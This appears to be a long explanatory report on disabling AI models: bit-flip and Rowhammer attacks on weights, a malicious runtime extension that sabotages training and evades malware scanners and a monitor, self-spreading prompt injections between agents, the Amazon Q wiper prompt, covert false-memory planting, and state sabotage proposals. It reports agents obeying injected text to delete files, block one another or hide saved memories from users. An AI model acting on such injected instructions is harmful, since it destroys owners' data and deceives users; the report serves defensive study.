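The flip adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies almost any weight between −1 and 1 by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. It turns a weight of exactly 1 into infinity. Flipping most other bits changes a weight far less. For example, flipping the sign bit turns 0.5 into −0.5, and flipping the last bit of the fraction turns 0.5 into about 0.5005.

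One very large weight can dominate everything computed after it. Suppose a unit in the model multiplies 4,096 inputs by their weights and adds the results. If each input is about 1 in size, each weight is about 0.02 and the signs are random, the sum is typically about 0.02 × √4,096 = 1.28. If a bit flip changes one weight from 0.02 to about 1,311, that weight's product is roughly a thousand times larger than all the others combined. The next layers take the result as their input, and many models also rescale each layer's values to a standard size, which shrinks the correct values towards zero.

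Weights stored as 8-bit integers, a common way to save memory, are less vulnerable to bit flips because they have no exponent. One flip can change such a weight by at most 128, on a scale of 256 values, so the attacker has to choose the bits more carefully.

### How few bits disable a language model

According to *TFL* (2026), a paper on bit-flip attacks, attackers usually find the most harmful bits with gradients, which estimate how much the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. Computing gradients requires a copy of the model. If the developer has published the weights, the attacker can search for these bits on their own computer and needs the victim's machine only to flip them.

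*BitFlipScope* (2025), a paper on locating and repairing such damage, collects several results. Flipping 13 bits cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, from 69.8% to 0.1%. Language models have far more weights, but their size hasn't always protected them. An attack called GenBFA cut the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, stored as 8-bit integers, from 67.3% to 0% by flipping three of its roughly 64 billion bits, or one in 21 billion. Random guessing would score above 0% on a multiple-choice test, so the model had probably stopped giving recognisable answers.

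*SBFA* (2025) reports that flipping a single bit reduced accuracy to near zero in several language models and number formats. The harmful bits lay in many layers, so a developer can't protect a model by guarding one part of it. Flips that ruined a model's performance on one task generally ruined it on others too.

Random flips are much less dangerous, but they occasionally hit the same weak points. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, by flipping each bit of its main weights with a probability of 0.03%. The model has about 85 million of these weights, stored at eight bits each, so each trial flipped roughly 200,000 bits. Most of the 500 trials left the model close to normal, but in 26 trials (5.2%) its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose above 100, the paper's threshold for catastrophic failure. When the researchers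 replayed the flips from failed trials one at a time, they found some that could cause the collapse on their own. The paper also proposes a defence that requires no retraining.

Larger models seem to tolerate more damage. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) tested models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. After 5,000 flips, the smallest had an accuracy of 0.048 (where 1 is perfect) and the largest 0.584. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.407 after 500 flips and 0.153 after 5,000.

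The paper attributes this to redundancy in large models, but 5,000 flips also affect a much smaller share of their weights, one in 14 million in the largest model compared with one in 300,000 in the smallest. Testing every model with the same number of flips is fair for an attacker who can make only a limited number. But a fault that affected all memory equally would cause about 47 times as many flips in the largest model as in the smallest. If *SBFA* is right that one well-chosen flip is enough, a model's size protects it only against poorly chosen flips.

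*TFL* describes an attack called SilentStriker that makes a model's answers wrong while its writing stays fluent. An operator would quickly notice a model that produces nonsense, but this kind of damage could go unnoticed for much longer.

### Flipping bits from a neighbouring program

Most of these experiments assume that an attacker can flip any bits they choose. Rowhammer is one way to flip bits in real memory. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away, so the hardware refreshes every row of cells many times a second. If a program repeatedly reads the same few rows between refreshes, the neighbouring rows lose charge faster and some of their bits can flip.

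Researchers had studied Rowhammer for years on the main memory of ordinary computers. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to make it work on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with 48 GB of memory. Reading memory takes about four times as long on a graphics card as on a CPU, and the A6000 refreshes its rows every 22 milliseconds, so a simple program couldn't read them often enough. Spreading the reads over many parallel threads made the attack about five times faster. Even so, the team found only eight bit flips in the four sections of memory tested.

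Lin and colleagues tried the attack on five image classifiers with FP16 weights, including AlexNet and ResNet-50. Flipping a single bit, the top bit of a weight's exponent, cut their accuracy by 56% to 80%. In one case accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system*.

The team was somewhat lucky with its card. A weak memory cell always falls on the same bit position in a 16-bit weight. If eight weak cells are spread at random among the 16 positions, the chance that at least one falls on the top exponent bit is 1 − (15/16)⁸, or about 40%. That cell must also flip from 0 to 1, not from 1 to 0.

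The attacker must run programs on the same card as the victim and get the victim's weights into a weak spot in the card's memory. This is possible where a cloud service lets several customers take turns on one card. Typing questions into a chatbot does not give this access, and a company that rents whole machines does not share its cards. Lin and colleagues also assumed that error correction was off, a setting some cloud providers allow. Malware that already runs under the same account as the model does not need Rowhammer, because it can usually overwrite the weights directly.

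### From a wrong answer to the whole machine

In April 2026, researchers published three more attacks of this kind: GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge. They flip bits in the card's page tables, which record where each program's data sits in memory. Changing an entry lets the attacker's program read and write other programs' data on the card. The program can then change any weight, even one that isn't stored in a weak cell. ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026) reports that GPUBreach silently cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0%.

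All three can also take over the computer that contains the card. GPUBreach does this through bugs in NVIDIA's driver, the software that connects the card to the operating system (The Hacker News, 2026). An attacker who gets that far can delete the weights on the machine's disks and steal any credentials stored there, which would do more harm than ruining the running model. An IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, blocks GDDRHammer and GeForge but not GPUBreach, according to TechRadar. It is off on most systems because it slows them down.

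The number of bit flips varies widely between cards. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) reports that GeForge produced 1,171 on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX 6000. Tom's Hardware says that researchers tested 25 cards with GDDR6 memory but failed to break the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7.

The largest models usually run on data-centre chips such as NVIDIA's H100, which use a different type of memory called HBM. The April attacks and GPUHammer all targeted GDDR6, and nobody in this line of work has yet ruined a model on a chip with HBM. But HBM is also vulnerable in principle. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which bits in an older version, HBM2, began to flip after about 20,000 activations of a row.

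### What error-correcting memory prevents and costs

Error-correcting memory, or ECC, stores extra check bits with each group of data bits. In the usual design, the hardware can repair one flipped bit in a group and detect two. Three flips can look like a different single error, and the hardware then "repairs" the group to a wrong value. ECC would probably have repaired all eight of GPUHammer's scattered flips, and NVIDIA advised owners worried about Rowhammer to switch it on.

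Tom's Hardware notes that ECC takes up memory and slows the card, and that some cards don't offer it. The lost memory matters most for a model that only just fits on its card, since the owner may then need a second card or a more compressed model.

In August 2026, the Toronto group behind GPUHammer published GPUThor, an attack that causes up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as GPUHammer, according to CyberInsider (2026). TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reports 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four GPUs with error correction (ECC) turned off.

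A rough calculation shows why so many flips can overwhelm ECC. Assume groups of 64 data bits, which gives 125 million groups per gigabyte, and suppose that *n* flips fall at random and are all present at once. The expected number of groups with two flips is about *n*² / (2 × 125 million):

- 8 flips: almost none
- 72,000 flips: about 21
- 377,000 flips: about 570

At the highest rate, about one group in every two gigabytes would contain three flips. These figures are only a guide, because real flips aren't spread evenly and an attacker can aim for places where they cluster. With ECC on, the researchers saw a number of double errors and two triple errors that the hardware corrected to the wrong value, which fits the figures.

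When ECC detects a double error, the card can't repair the data, so it stops. On an A6000 with ECC on, GPUThor forced a reset about every two hours, which killed every program on the card. Within a day, the card reported that it was ready for return to the manufacturer. ECC therefore mostly turned silent corruption into crashes. Crashes are much better for anyone who relies on the model's answers, but repeated crashes could still delay a large training run. The owner might also blame the card and replace it, and the attack could then resume on the new one.

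Accounts differ on how serious GPUThor is. *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, in The Next Web, reports that the attack gave an ordinary program full control of the machine on four workstation cards, even with ECC on. Root (2026) calls the attack "partially effective" and largely theoretical in *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky. Both descriptions seem fair. The attack worked in the laboratory, but only on cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which dates from 2020. The attacker also has to run programs on the victim's card. When the April attacks appeared, TechRadar knew of no use of Rowhammer outside research. That could change, since the researchers planned to release GPUThor's code on 15 November 2026.

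### What AiSPY can read and change

Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, built AiSPY as an extension to a runtime, the software that carries out a model's calculations on a particular chip. It doesn't depend on faulty memory. Runtimes accept extensions from outsiders because no single developer can support every chip, and they give the extensions direct access to the data because copying it would be slow. A victim might install AiSPY from PyPI, believing that it speeds up training. The paper cites the March 2026 LiteLLM compromise as a precedent but dates it to 2024.

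In Microsoft's open-source ONNX Runtime, AiSPY can read and change the weights and their gradients at every training step, just before the optimizer acts on them. It can also track how far training has progressed and read the model's intermediate results and the current batch of training data with its labels, but it never has access to the whole dataset at once.

TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running finished models, gives plug-ins less access, passing each one only the data for its own operation. PyTorch also offers no equivalent view of the whole calculation, but malicious code in any package that the training program loads could reach the gradients through documented functions.

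The usual checks don't cover what AiSPY does. An audit of the training data finds nothing wrong because the data is clean. A signature or an independent rebuild confirms which package the victim installed, but not what the package does to the weights. Inspecting the calculation is difficult because runtimes merge and rearrange operations for speed. The result differs between chips and software versions, so there is no standard version to compare it with. AiSPY also uses the same multiplications and comparisons as legitimate extensions.

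Rahaman and colleagues ran five malware scanners on AiSPY, and none identified it as malicious. They acknowledge that no public detection rules cover this type of malware, so the result shows a gap in the rules more than an ability to evade detection. Somebody could write a rule for AiSPY fairly quickly, but a new variant might evade it.

### Losing one or two points

The goal of the sabotage experiment was to lower a model's accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points, a drop small enough for the victim to blame on bad luck or poor settings. The code added random noise to the gradients once training had nearly finished. By that stage the useful part of each gradient is small, so the noise keeps the model from settling on its best weights.

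The team tested three image classifiers on three standard image datasets and ran each combination three times. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The mean loss is 1.4 points. A caption elsewhere in the paper gives 1.75, which doesn't match these results. Only five of the nine combinations reached the target loss of at least 1 point.

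ResNet-50 lost more than the shallower ResNet-18 on two of the three datasets, although Rahaman and colleagues say that deeper ResNets resist the sabotage better. Noise strength is a simpler explanation than depth, because the model given the stronger noise setting lost more on every dataset.

The paper also says that the losses fall within the normal variation between runs, but its figures contradict this for the larger losses. Clean runs of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 averaged 91.8% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so a loss of 2.5 points is about 25 standard deviations. As with fast16, the sabotage would stay hidden only as long as nobody repeated the work on a clean, separate system.

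It is hard to say how well this would work on a large language model. ResNet-50 has only about 23 million parameters, and the ImageNet tests only fine-tuned existing models. The team used a basic optimizer, but most language model developers use ones that rescale each gradient by its recent size, which could weaken or strengthen the noise. The experiment also appears to have added the noise in an ordinary training script, with settings that varied between combinations. A real extension would need settings that work without advance knowledge of the model being trained.

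### Twenty-five weights

AiSPY can also destroy a model's accuracy. During the last three passes through the training data, it uses the gradients to work out which weights matter most, then saves a list of 25 in a 200-byte file. Once the model is in service, AiSPY flips the signs of those weights in about a millisecond.

On ImageNet, the attack cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 89.0% to 0.5% and that of ViT-B/16, a larger classifier, from 90.1% to 20.9%. The damage was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the models kept 56% to 62% accuracy. An earlier method that searches for weak points only during the attack reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet only to 50.3%, and needed about 21 GB of extra memory.

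The team also tested a LLaMA language model with almost 13 billion parameters on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Flipping 25 signs lowered its score from 95.2% to 52.1%, about the same as guessing. Flipping six exponent bits instead lowered it to 38.4%. The task is easy and has only two possible answers, so these scores give little evidence of how the damaged model would write or reason.

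To test whether a monitor could detect AiSPY, the researchers recorded statistics such as the timing and average output of each layer. They collected 150 records during attacks and 150 without an attack, then trained a program to tell them apart. It was right 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. But only 50 of the attack records came from attempts to damage the model as a whole. The monitor also never compared the weights with a clean copy, which would have immediately revealed the 25 changed signs.

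### When reloading helps

Rowhammer changes a model's weights in the card's memory and leaves the file on disk intact. If the model is only answering questions, the operator can repair it in minutes by reloading the weights. The operator should reload them from the stored file, because machines that copy weights from one another to save time could pass on the damaged version. The damage will return if the attacker still has access to the card.

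Reloading a model in service would stop AiSPY's attack only briefly, because the extension still has its list of 25 weights and can flip them again. The operator has to remove the extension first.

During training, a bit flip in memory can become permanent, because memory holds the newest version of the model and the next checkpoint will save it with the damage. A weight of 32,768 would probably disrupt training so badly that engineers would notice and return to an earlier checkpoint. A smaller error might survive into the finished model unless later training happened to correct it.

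AiSPY's sabotage is in the saved model from the start, so reloading the model restores the same inferior weights. Comparing the file with its recorded fingerprint doesn't reveal the sabotage, because the file is exactly what training produced.

The surest remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before the noise began and repeat the rest of the training with clean software. In the nine tests, the noise began between 53% and 87% of the way through, so the victim would have to repeat the last 13% to 47%. In a run the size of Llama 3's, which took 864,000 accelerator-days, that would be about 112,000 to 406,000 accelerator-days. Continuing from the damaged checkpoint with clean software and larger adjustments might undo most of the damage with less computation. Either way, the victim first has to discover the sabotage, and the surest remedy also requires having kept a checkpoint from before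 it began.

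## Text that spreads between AI agents and stops them

GPUHammer and AiSPY stop a model from working properly by changing its weights. An attacker can also disable an AI agent with ordinary text, without changing the weights. This works if the text reaches the agent, for example in an email or on a web page, and the model treats it as an instruction. If the text also tells the agent to pass it on, it can spread between agents much as a worm spreads between machines.

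### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, attackers hide malicious instructions in websites, documents or emails that an AI system will read (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). This works because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's email as one stream of text, and it has no reliable way to tell which parts to obey. Training makes models more resistant, but OpenAI has said the problem may never be fully solved.

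A self-copying prompt includes an additional instruction to repeat the whole text in the output. When another agent reads that output, the cycle starts again. The program in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) instead uses a language model to work out how to break into each machine it finds.

### Morris II

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, demonstrated a self-copying prompt called Morris II, after the internet worm of 1988. Their targets were email assistants that look up relevant old messages before writing a new one. The malicious email has three parts: a jailbreak (*j*), which is text meant to make the model ignore its usual rules, an instruction to copy the text (*r*) and a harmful task (*m*). If *G* is the model and *p* is the result of the task, then:

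G(j + r + m) → j + r + m + p

Since *j*, *r* and *m* all appear in the output, the next assistant receives a working copy. The recipient doesn't have to click anything, but the assistant must store the email and later retrieve it because it is relevant to a new message.

The test used real emails from the failed energy company Enron, and the harmful task was to collect private information. About one in five of the emails that the assistants wrote compromised a new assistant. The team ran the worm only in a laboratory, on an application it had built. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the result as proof that such a worm is feasible, with no sign of one spreading on public email systems.

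Cohen and colleagues also built a filter that compares a model's input with its output and raises an alarm if too much of the text is the same. It caught every worm in the main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary messages. At those rates, if one email in 1,000 carried a worm, a million emails would produce 1,000 correct alarms and about 15,000 false ones.

### CORBA: agents that block each other

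*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed to stop agents from working, whereas Morris II stole data. The attack targets multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a job and message each other. The CORBA prompt makes an agent repeat the same useless response and send the prompt to its neighbours. Each response contains the instruction to continue, so the agent keeps using computing time without doing its job.

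The team tested two popular frameworks for building such systems, AutoGen and Camel, with three, five or ten agents. It ran each arrangement ten times and gave the prompt to one randomly chosen agent. The table shows the average share of agents blocked.

| Model | AutoGen, 3 agents | AutoGen, 10 agents | Camel, 3 agents | Camel, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 79% | 100% | 92% |
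| GPT-4 | 77% | 66% | 90% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63% | 56% | 70% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 70% | 30% | 67% | 36% |

In these tests every agent could see every message, and the attack peaked in fewer than two turns on average. The practical damage could be worse than the percentages indicate, because if eight of ten agents are blocked, any job that needs three working agents will fail.

In networks where agents could message only certain others, CORBA blocked 57% to 98% of the agents and took 3.7 to 7.6 turns to peak. It was fastest in a star-shaped network, where one central agent is connected to all the rest. In a free conversation among six agents, it blocked nearly all of them within 20 turns.

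A cruder prompt, which told agents to repeat their last action 100 times and ask others to do the same, blocked more agents than CORBA did on GPT-3.5-turbo in both frameworks. All four models are well behind current ones, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how a system built today would behave.

Zhou and colleagues tried three defences. They asked GPT-4o to rate how dangerous the prompt was. They also had a model monitor the agents' conversation, but it intercepted less than a quarter of the attacks. Finally, they measured perplexity, which is how hard text is for a model to predict, because some malicious prompts are strings of odd characters that score high. On one model, CORBA's text scored 1.95 and normal text scored 1.93, so this check couldn't separate them.

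These failures are less worrying than they look. The instructions for the first two checks mentioned violence, pornography and general safety hazards, and a request to repeat a message doesn't obviously fall under any of these. A filter that looks for repeated text, like the one built for Morris II, seems much better suited to this attack, but the team didn't test one. A limit on the number of turns would at least limit the resources an attack could use up.

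*From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) describes another way to stop a group of agents. A shopping agent visits a fake review site, which extracts the agent's role. A second site instructs another agent to hand a made-up problem back to the shopping agent, and the two agents pass the problem back and forth until the run crashes. A single agent isn't vulnerable to this attack because it has no other agent to hand the problem to.

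### Self-copying text on newer models

More recent experiments have used agents that can do much more than an email assistant. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, a program that lets an agent run commands, manage files and send messages on its owner's behalf. OpenClaw loads a set of instruction files whenever a session starts. AgentWorm gets an agent to add the malicious text to one of those files, so the agent reads it again after every restart.

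The team counted an attack as successful only if the text got into the file, its harmful task ran after a restart and the agent then sent the text on. The success rate was 63% across 2,250 trials on five models, ranging from 40% on Kimi-K2.5 to 84% on Minimax-M2.5. One of the three harmful tasks used up the machine's processor time and memory, along with the owner's paid access to the model. Attacks with this task succeeded 62% of the time.

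The worm spread best through skills, which are add-on packages that agents install from a public marketplace, and succeeded in 82% of those trials. When agents had to retype the malicious text, they paraphrased it, which gradually made it less effective. Retyped text passed from one agent to the next 74% of the time, compared with 96% for skills. At those rates, about 22% of chains would survive five steps with retyping (0.74⁵), compared with about 82% through skills (0.96⁵).

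Paraphrasing doesn't always weaken an attack, though. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL, passed malicious instructions along a chain of 20 agents. At each step the researchers deleted every file except SOUL.md, which describes an agent's personality and goals. According to the Russian security magazine Xakep, all four practical instructions reached the end of the chain, and some had changed in ways that made them more infectious.

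One of those instructions, to delete files, convinced Claude Haiku 4.5 that it was on a shared machine that a previous user had left in a mess. The agent deleted a directory containing passwords, keys and a software project. This happened in a sandbox, but on a working machine the result would have been much like that of a wiper.

*Mind Viruses* also reports that adding one paragraph to the agents' instructions, warning them about self-spreading ideas, stopped nearly all transmission. The researchers tried more than 150 versions of the attack against warned Haiku agents, and none infected more than one agent in a chain. Attackers with more time might do better, and a warning about spreading may not help against text that harms only the agent that reads it.

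Self-copying text can also spread through a commercial product, Microsoft's Copilot. Security researcher Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a Word document as tiny white text, which people can't see but Copilot can read. When someone used the document as a source for a new one, Copilot copied the instructions across. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, reports that two attempted fixes failed and that Måløy published his findings after 144 days, with the problem still unfixed. This worm spreads only when people reuse documents, so it would probably spread more slowly than one among agents that message each other automatically.

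Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack-finding system, also discovered self-copying prompts, but only in simulations. By OpenAI's own figures, training against GPT-Red's attacks gave GPT-5.6 Sol six times fewer failures on the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection. Direct injections come in the user's message, whereas a worm usually arrives in something the agent reads while working.

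### The wiper prompt in Amazon Q

In July 2025 an attacker put a destructive prompt into a released version of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, through its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that the extension had been installed more than 964,000 times. That is an all-time total, and far fewer people may have received the bad version.

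The attacker said he had proposed a change to the extension's public code on 13 July and then received "admin credentials on a silver platter". AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that Amazon's build system held a GitHub token with too much access, which the attacker used to add code to the project. The normal release process then included that code in version 1.84.0, which came out on 17 July.

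The added code was supposed to start the assistant and give it a prompt. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) says the prompt described the assistant's job as cleaning the system and instructed it to delete local files, cloud storage, servers and user accounts. As at Stryker, legitimate software would have done the wiping. The prompt could not copy itself, so this was a supply-chain attack that used a plain-English prompt as the wiper.

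Amazon said the code did no damage because a syntax error kept it from running. The company replaced the stolen credentials and released a clean version, 1.85.0. The attacker reportedly wanted to expose weak security, so he may have broken the code on purpose, but nobody has established that. Nobody knows how often the assistant would have followed the instructions, either. It might have refused, asked the user first or lacked permission to delete the cloud accounts, but even a low success rate would have been serious across hundreds of thousands of machines.

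### False memories

If an agent remembers things between sessions, an attacker can plant a false memory, which is harder to notice. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents MemGhost, which does this with one email. The attacker never sees how the agent responds, so the researchers trained a model to write the emails by having it practise on a stand-in agent.

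A MemGhost attack counts as successful only if the agent saves the false memory, doesn't mention this to its user, and the memory affects what the agent does in a later session. On 56 test cases not used in training, the attack succeeded in 49 (87.5%) against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and in 40 (71.4%) against Anthropic's agent software with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers assumed that users don't see the agent's internal steps or check its stored memories. This is realistic for most users, but a program that listed every new memory for approval would give the user a chance to catch the attack.

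False memories can cause silent corruption. For example, an agent that wrongly remembers its owner cancelling the nightly backups would still seem to work normally. Ordinary protection against prompt injection may not help much. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that existing defences fail to cover this kind of attack, and MemGhost still worked against the defences its makers tested.

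### What a restart repairs

None of these attacks changes the model's weights, so the operator doesn't have to retrain or restore the model. If the malicious text exists only in the current conversation, as it could in a system hit by CORBA, ending the conversation and starting a new one should be enough.

Restarting an agent is not enough if it has saved the malicious text somewhere it will look again. Zhang, Wei and colleagues restarted infected OpenClaw agents five times in each of 90 trials, and the text was still in the instruction file every time. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) divide the attack into three steps: the agent saves the attacker's text, later reads it back, and then does something harmful. They consider the second step the most dangerous, because a poisoned file does nothing until its contents reach the model.

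The operator therefore has to find every place the text could come back from, including the agent's memory and instruction files, the original email, shared documents, installed skills and the message history of any channel the agent reads. Restoring the agent's files from a copy made before the attack is simpler than searching them, but it erases whatever the agent has legitimately learned since.

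A group of agents should stay offline until all of them are clean, because one that still carries the text can reinfect the rest. If the operator has a 95% chance of fully cleaning each agent, the chance of missing at least one of ten agents is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Clearing an agent's memory also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The owner of the directory that Claude Haiku deleted would need a backup to restore it, and would have to replace any passwords an agent had sent out. The model's weights could be at risk if the agent had permission to delete them, or if the developer later trained a model on conversations that contained the malicious text.

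## Proposals to disable an AI on purpose

Some strategists think governments should prepare to disable AI systems. One proposal is for states to threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects, to deter any of them from racing for dominance. Researchers have also studied how a government might destroy an AI that had escaped human control and copied itself around the world.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

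Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the first proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which prepares training data. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker.

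The argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, might be able to overpower every rival. It might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone.
2. Rivals couldn't trust that state's promises, so they would see its project as a threat to their survival.
3. They could sabotage the project, because it would depend on enormous data centres, scarce chips and companies with weak security.
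4. A state that expected to lose its project this way would have less reason to race.

The possible attacks escalate in five steps. The first is spying to find out what a rival is doing. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with weights or training data, or hackers spoil a training run, much as Stuxnet and fast16 spoiled other work. The third is open cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's cooling or power supply. The fourth is physical attacks on data centres, and the fifth is hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Malware would be used mostly in the second and third steps. An attacker who starts with the milder steps gives the rival a chance to back down and can see whether those steps are enough.

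Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to consider sabotage, though they say they aren't advocating an attack. They want agreed rules to make sabotage less dangerous. Under these rules, states would tell each other what they couldn't tolerate, accept inspections and build data centres away from cities. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals could no longer stop them.

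The idea of attacking data centres predates Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an international ban on advanced AI development and said countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. The attack in his plan would enforce an agreement, whereas MAIM could start without one.

### Knowing when to strike

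A threat works best if both sides know what would trigger it. Hendrycks and colleagues' main example of a trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. Each generation could build a better one, so a lead of a few months might grow into an overwhelming advantage.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this trigger comes very late and is hard to see. AI systems take over research gradually, so a developer may never take one step that clearly justifies an attack. A foreign government would have to judge the developer's progress through spies, and even developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do. Engineers also often improve a model after training by giving it new tools.

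Inspections would help detect violations, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could demand them under threat of sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat depends on detecting violations, which may require the inspections. A state could instead threaten something unrelated to AI, but that would escalate the dispute before anyone had proved a violation.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply published in a magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that most forecasts allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, and that spies and cyber units would be watching by then anyway. They add that a vague threat can still deter: US generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold by taking down the US power grid.

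That comparison helps with vague limits, but less with hidden violations. Everyone would notice if the power grid went down, but an AI company could start a recursion on machines it already used for ordinary research, and outsiders might see no change.

MIRI's solution is to set the limit earlier, for example at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Inspectors can count buildings and chips more easily than they can measure a model's abilities, but such a limit would also hold back useful AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that better monitoring could support earlier limits, so they disagree with MIRI more about where to start than about whether monitoring matters.

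### How long an attack would delay a project

Even if a rival knew when to act, malware might not do enough damage. MIRI points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier checkpoint. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) also say in *AI Integrity* that sabotage that makes a model less capable is fairly easy to detect, because ordinary tests would show the drop.

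But noticing a fault is easier than finding its cause, as the former colleagues' account of the ByteDance case suggests. A skilled state attacker might keep a team confused for longer.

Oscar Delaney, an AI policy researcher, considers sabotage to have worked if it causes a delay of at least six months. If each attack delayed a developer by one week, it would take 26 attacks to reach six months, and the developer would presumably improve its defences long before the last one. An attack that destroyed chips could cause a longer delay, especially if the supply of new ones was also blocked.

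MIRI doubts that malware could destroy enough of them. Stuxnet, it says, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips may also differ between sites and belong to different companies, and staff could switch off the power once they noticed the damage. Suppose malware permanently disabled 11% of the accelerators used for a 90-day training run, and the rest could share the work efficiently:

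90 days / 0.89 ≈ 101 days

The run would finish about 11 days late. Repeated breakdowns, which stall the whole run, would cost more.

The value of a delay also depends on what the attacker does with the time. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) estimated that China was about six months behind the US in AI. A six-month delay to US projects could let China catch up, but only if the US didn't delay Chinese projects as well. MIRI reports that in two tabletop exercises, players representing the two countries often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. Two games with few players are weak evidence, but they show how sabotage could become routine without ending the race.

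Sabotage might do more lasting harm by making a state distrust its own models. Delaney suggests that China could plant malicious code in a US training run, or claim to have done so, and that the US might then hesitate to use the model for military work. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. An attacker might be able to get such documents into training data through public websites, without entering the data centre. Such sabotage might not stop a project, however, because the developer could keep using the model for research and check its work.

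### Backups, bunkers and spare data centres

A developer could also prepare for sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the developer could rebuild damaged data centres, move a training run elsewhere or spread the work across many sites. With a clean backup of the weights, it wouldn't have to restart training from scratch.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such preparations would take considerable time and effort and make a project less competitive. The largest data centres produce so much heat that they are hard to put underground, and a rival might steal or sabotage the model before the work was finished. A state that ignored demands for inspections and carried on would reveal its intentions and give others a stronger case for acting.

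Protecting a model's weights is much cheaper than protecting a data centre. An offline copy of a trillion-parameter model fits on a few drives, while burying a large data centre is a huge construction project. The owner can use the copy to restore weights that malware has erased, but not to replace damaged chips. So MAIM depends much more on hardware being difficult to replace than on destroying files.

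Theft is another way to remove a rival's advantage. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM argues that stealing the weights counts as a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two sides. Stealing the weights, unlike destroying them, doesn't require finding every backup. But Delaney observes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that China has fewer chips than the US and might be unable to keep up even with the same models.

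If developers protected themselves well against hackers, the danger might grow. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM would then depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney concludes that supporters of MAIM might want AI companies to stop short of security level 5 (the highest in a RAND framework, meant to resist the most capable states) so that rivals could still use cyberattacks instead of missiles.

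This would be risky because security weak enough to let in a rival state's saboteurs might also let in thieves, perhaps including some of the criminal groups that already steal developers' credentials. Companies would face that risk every day, even though the deterrent might never work.

### From sabotage to war

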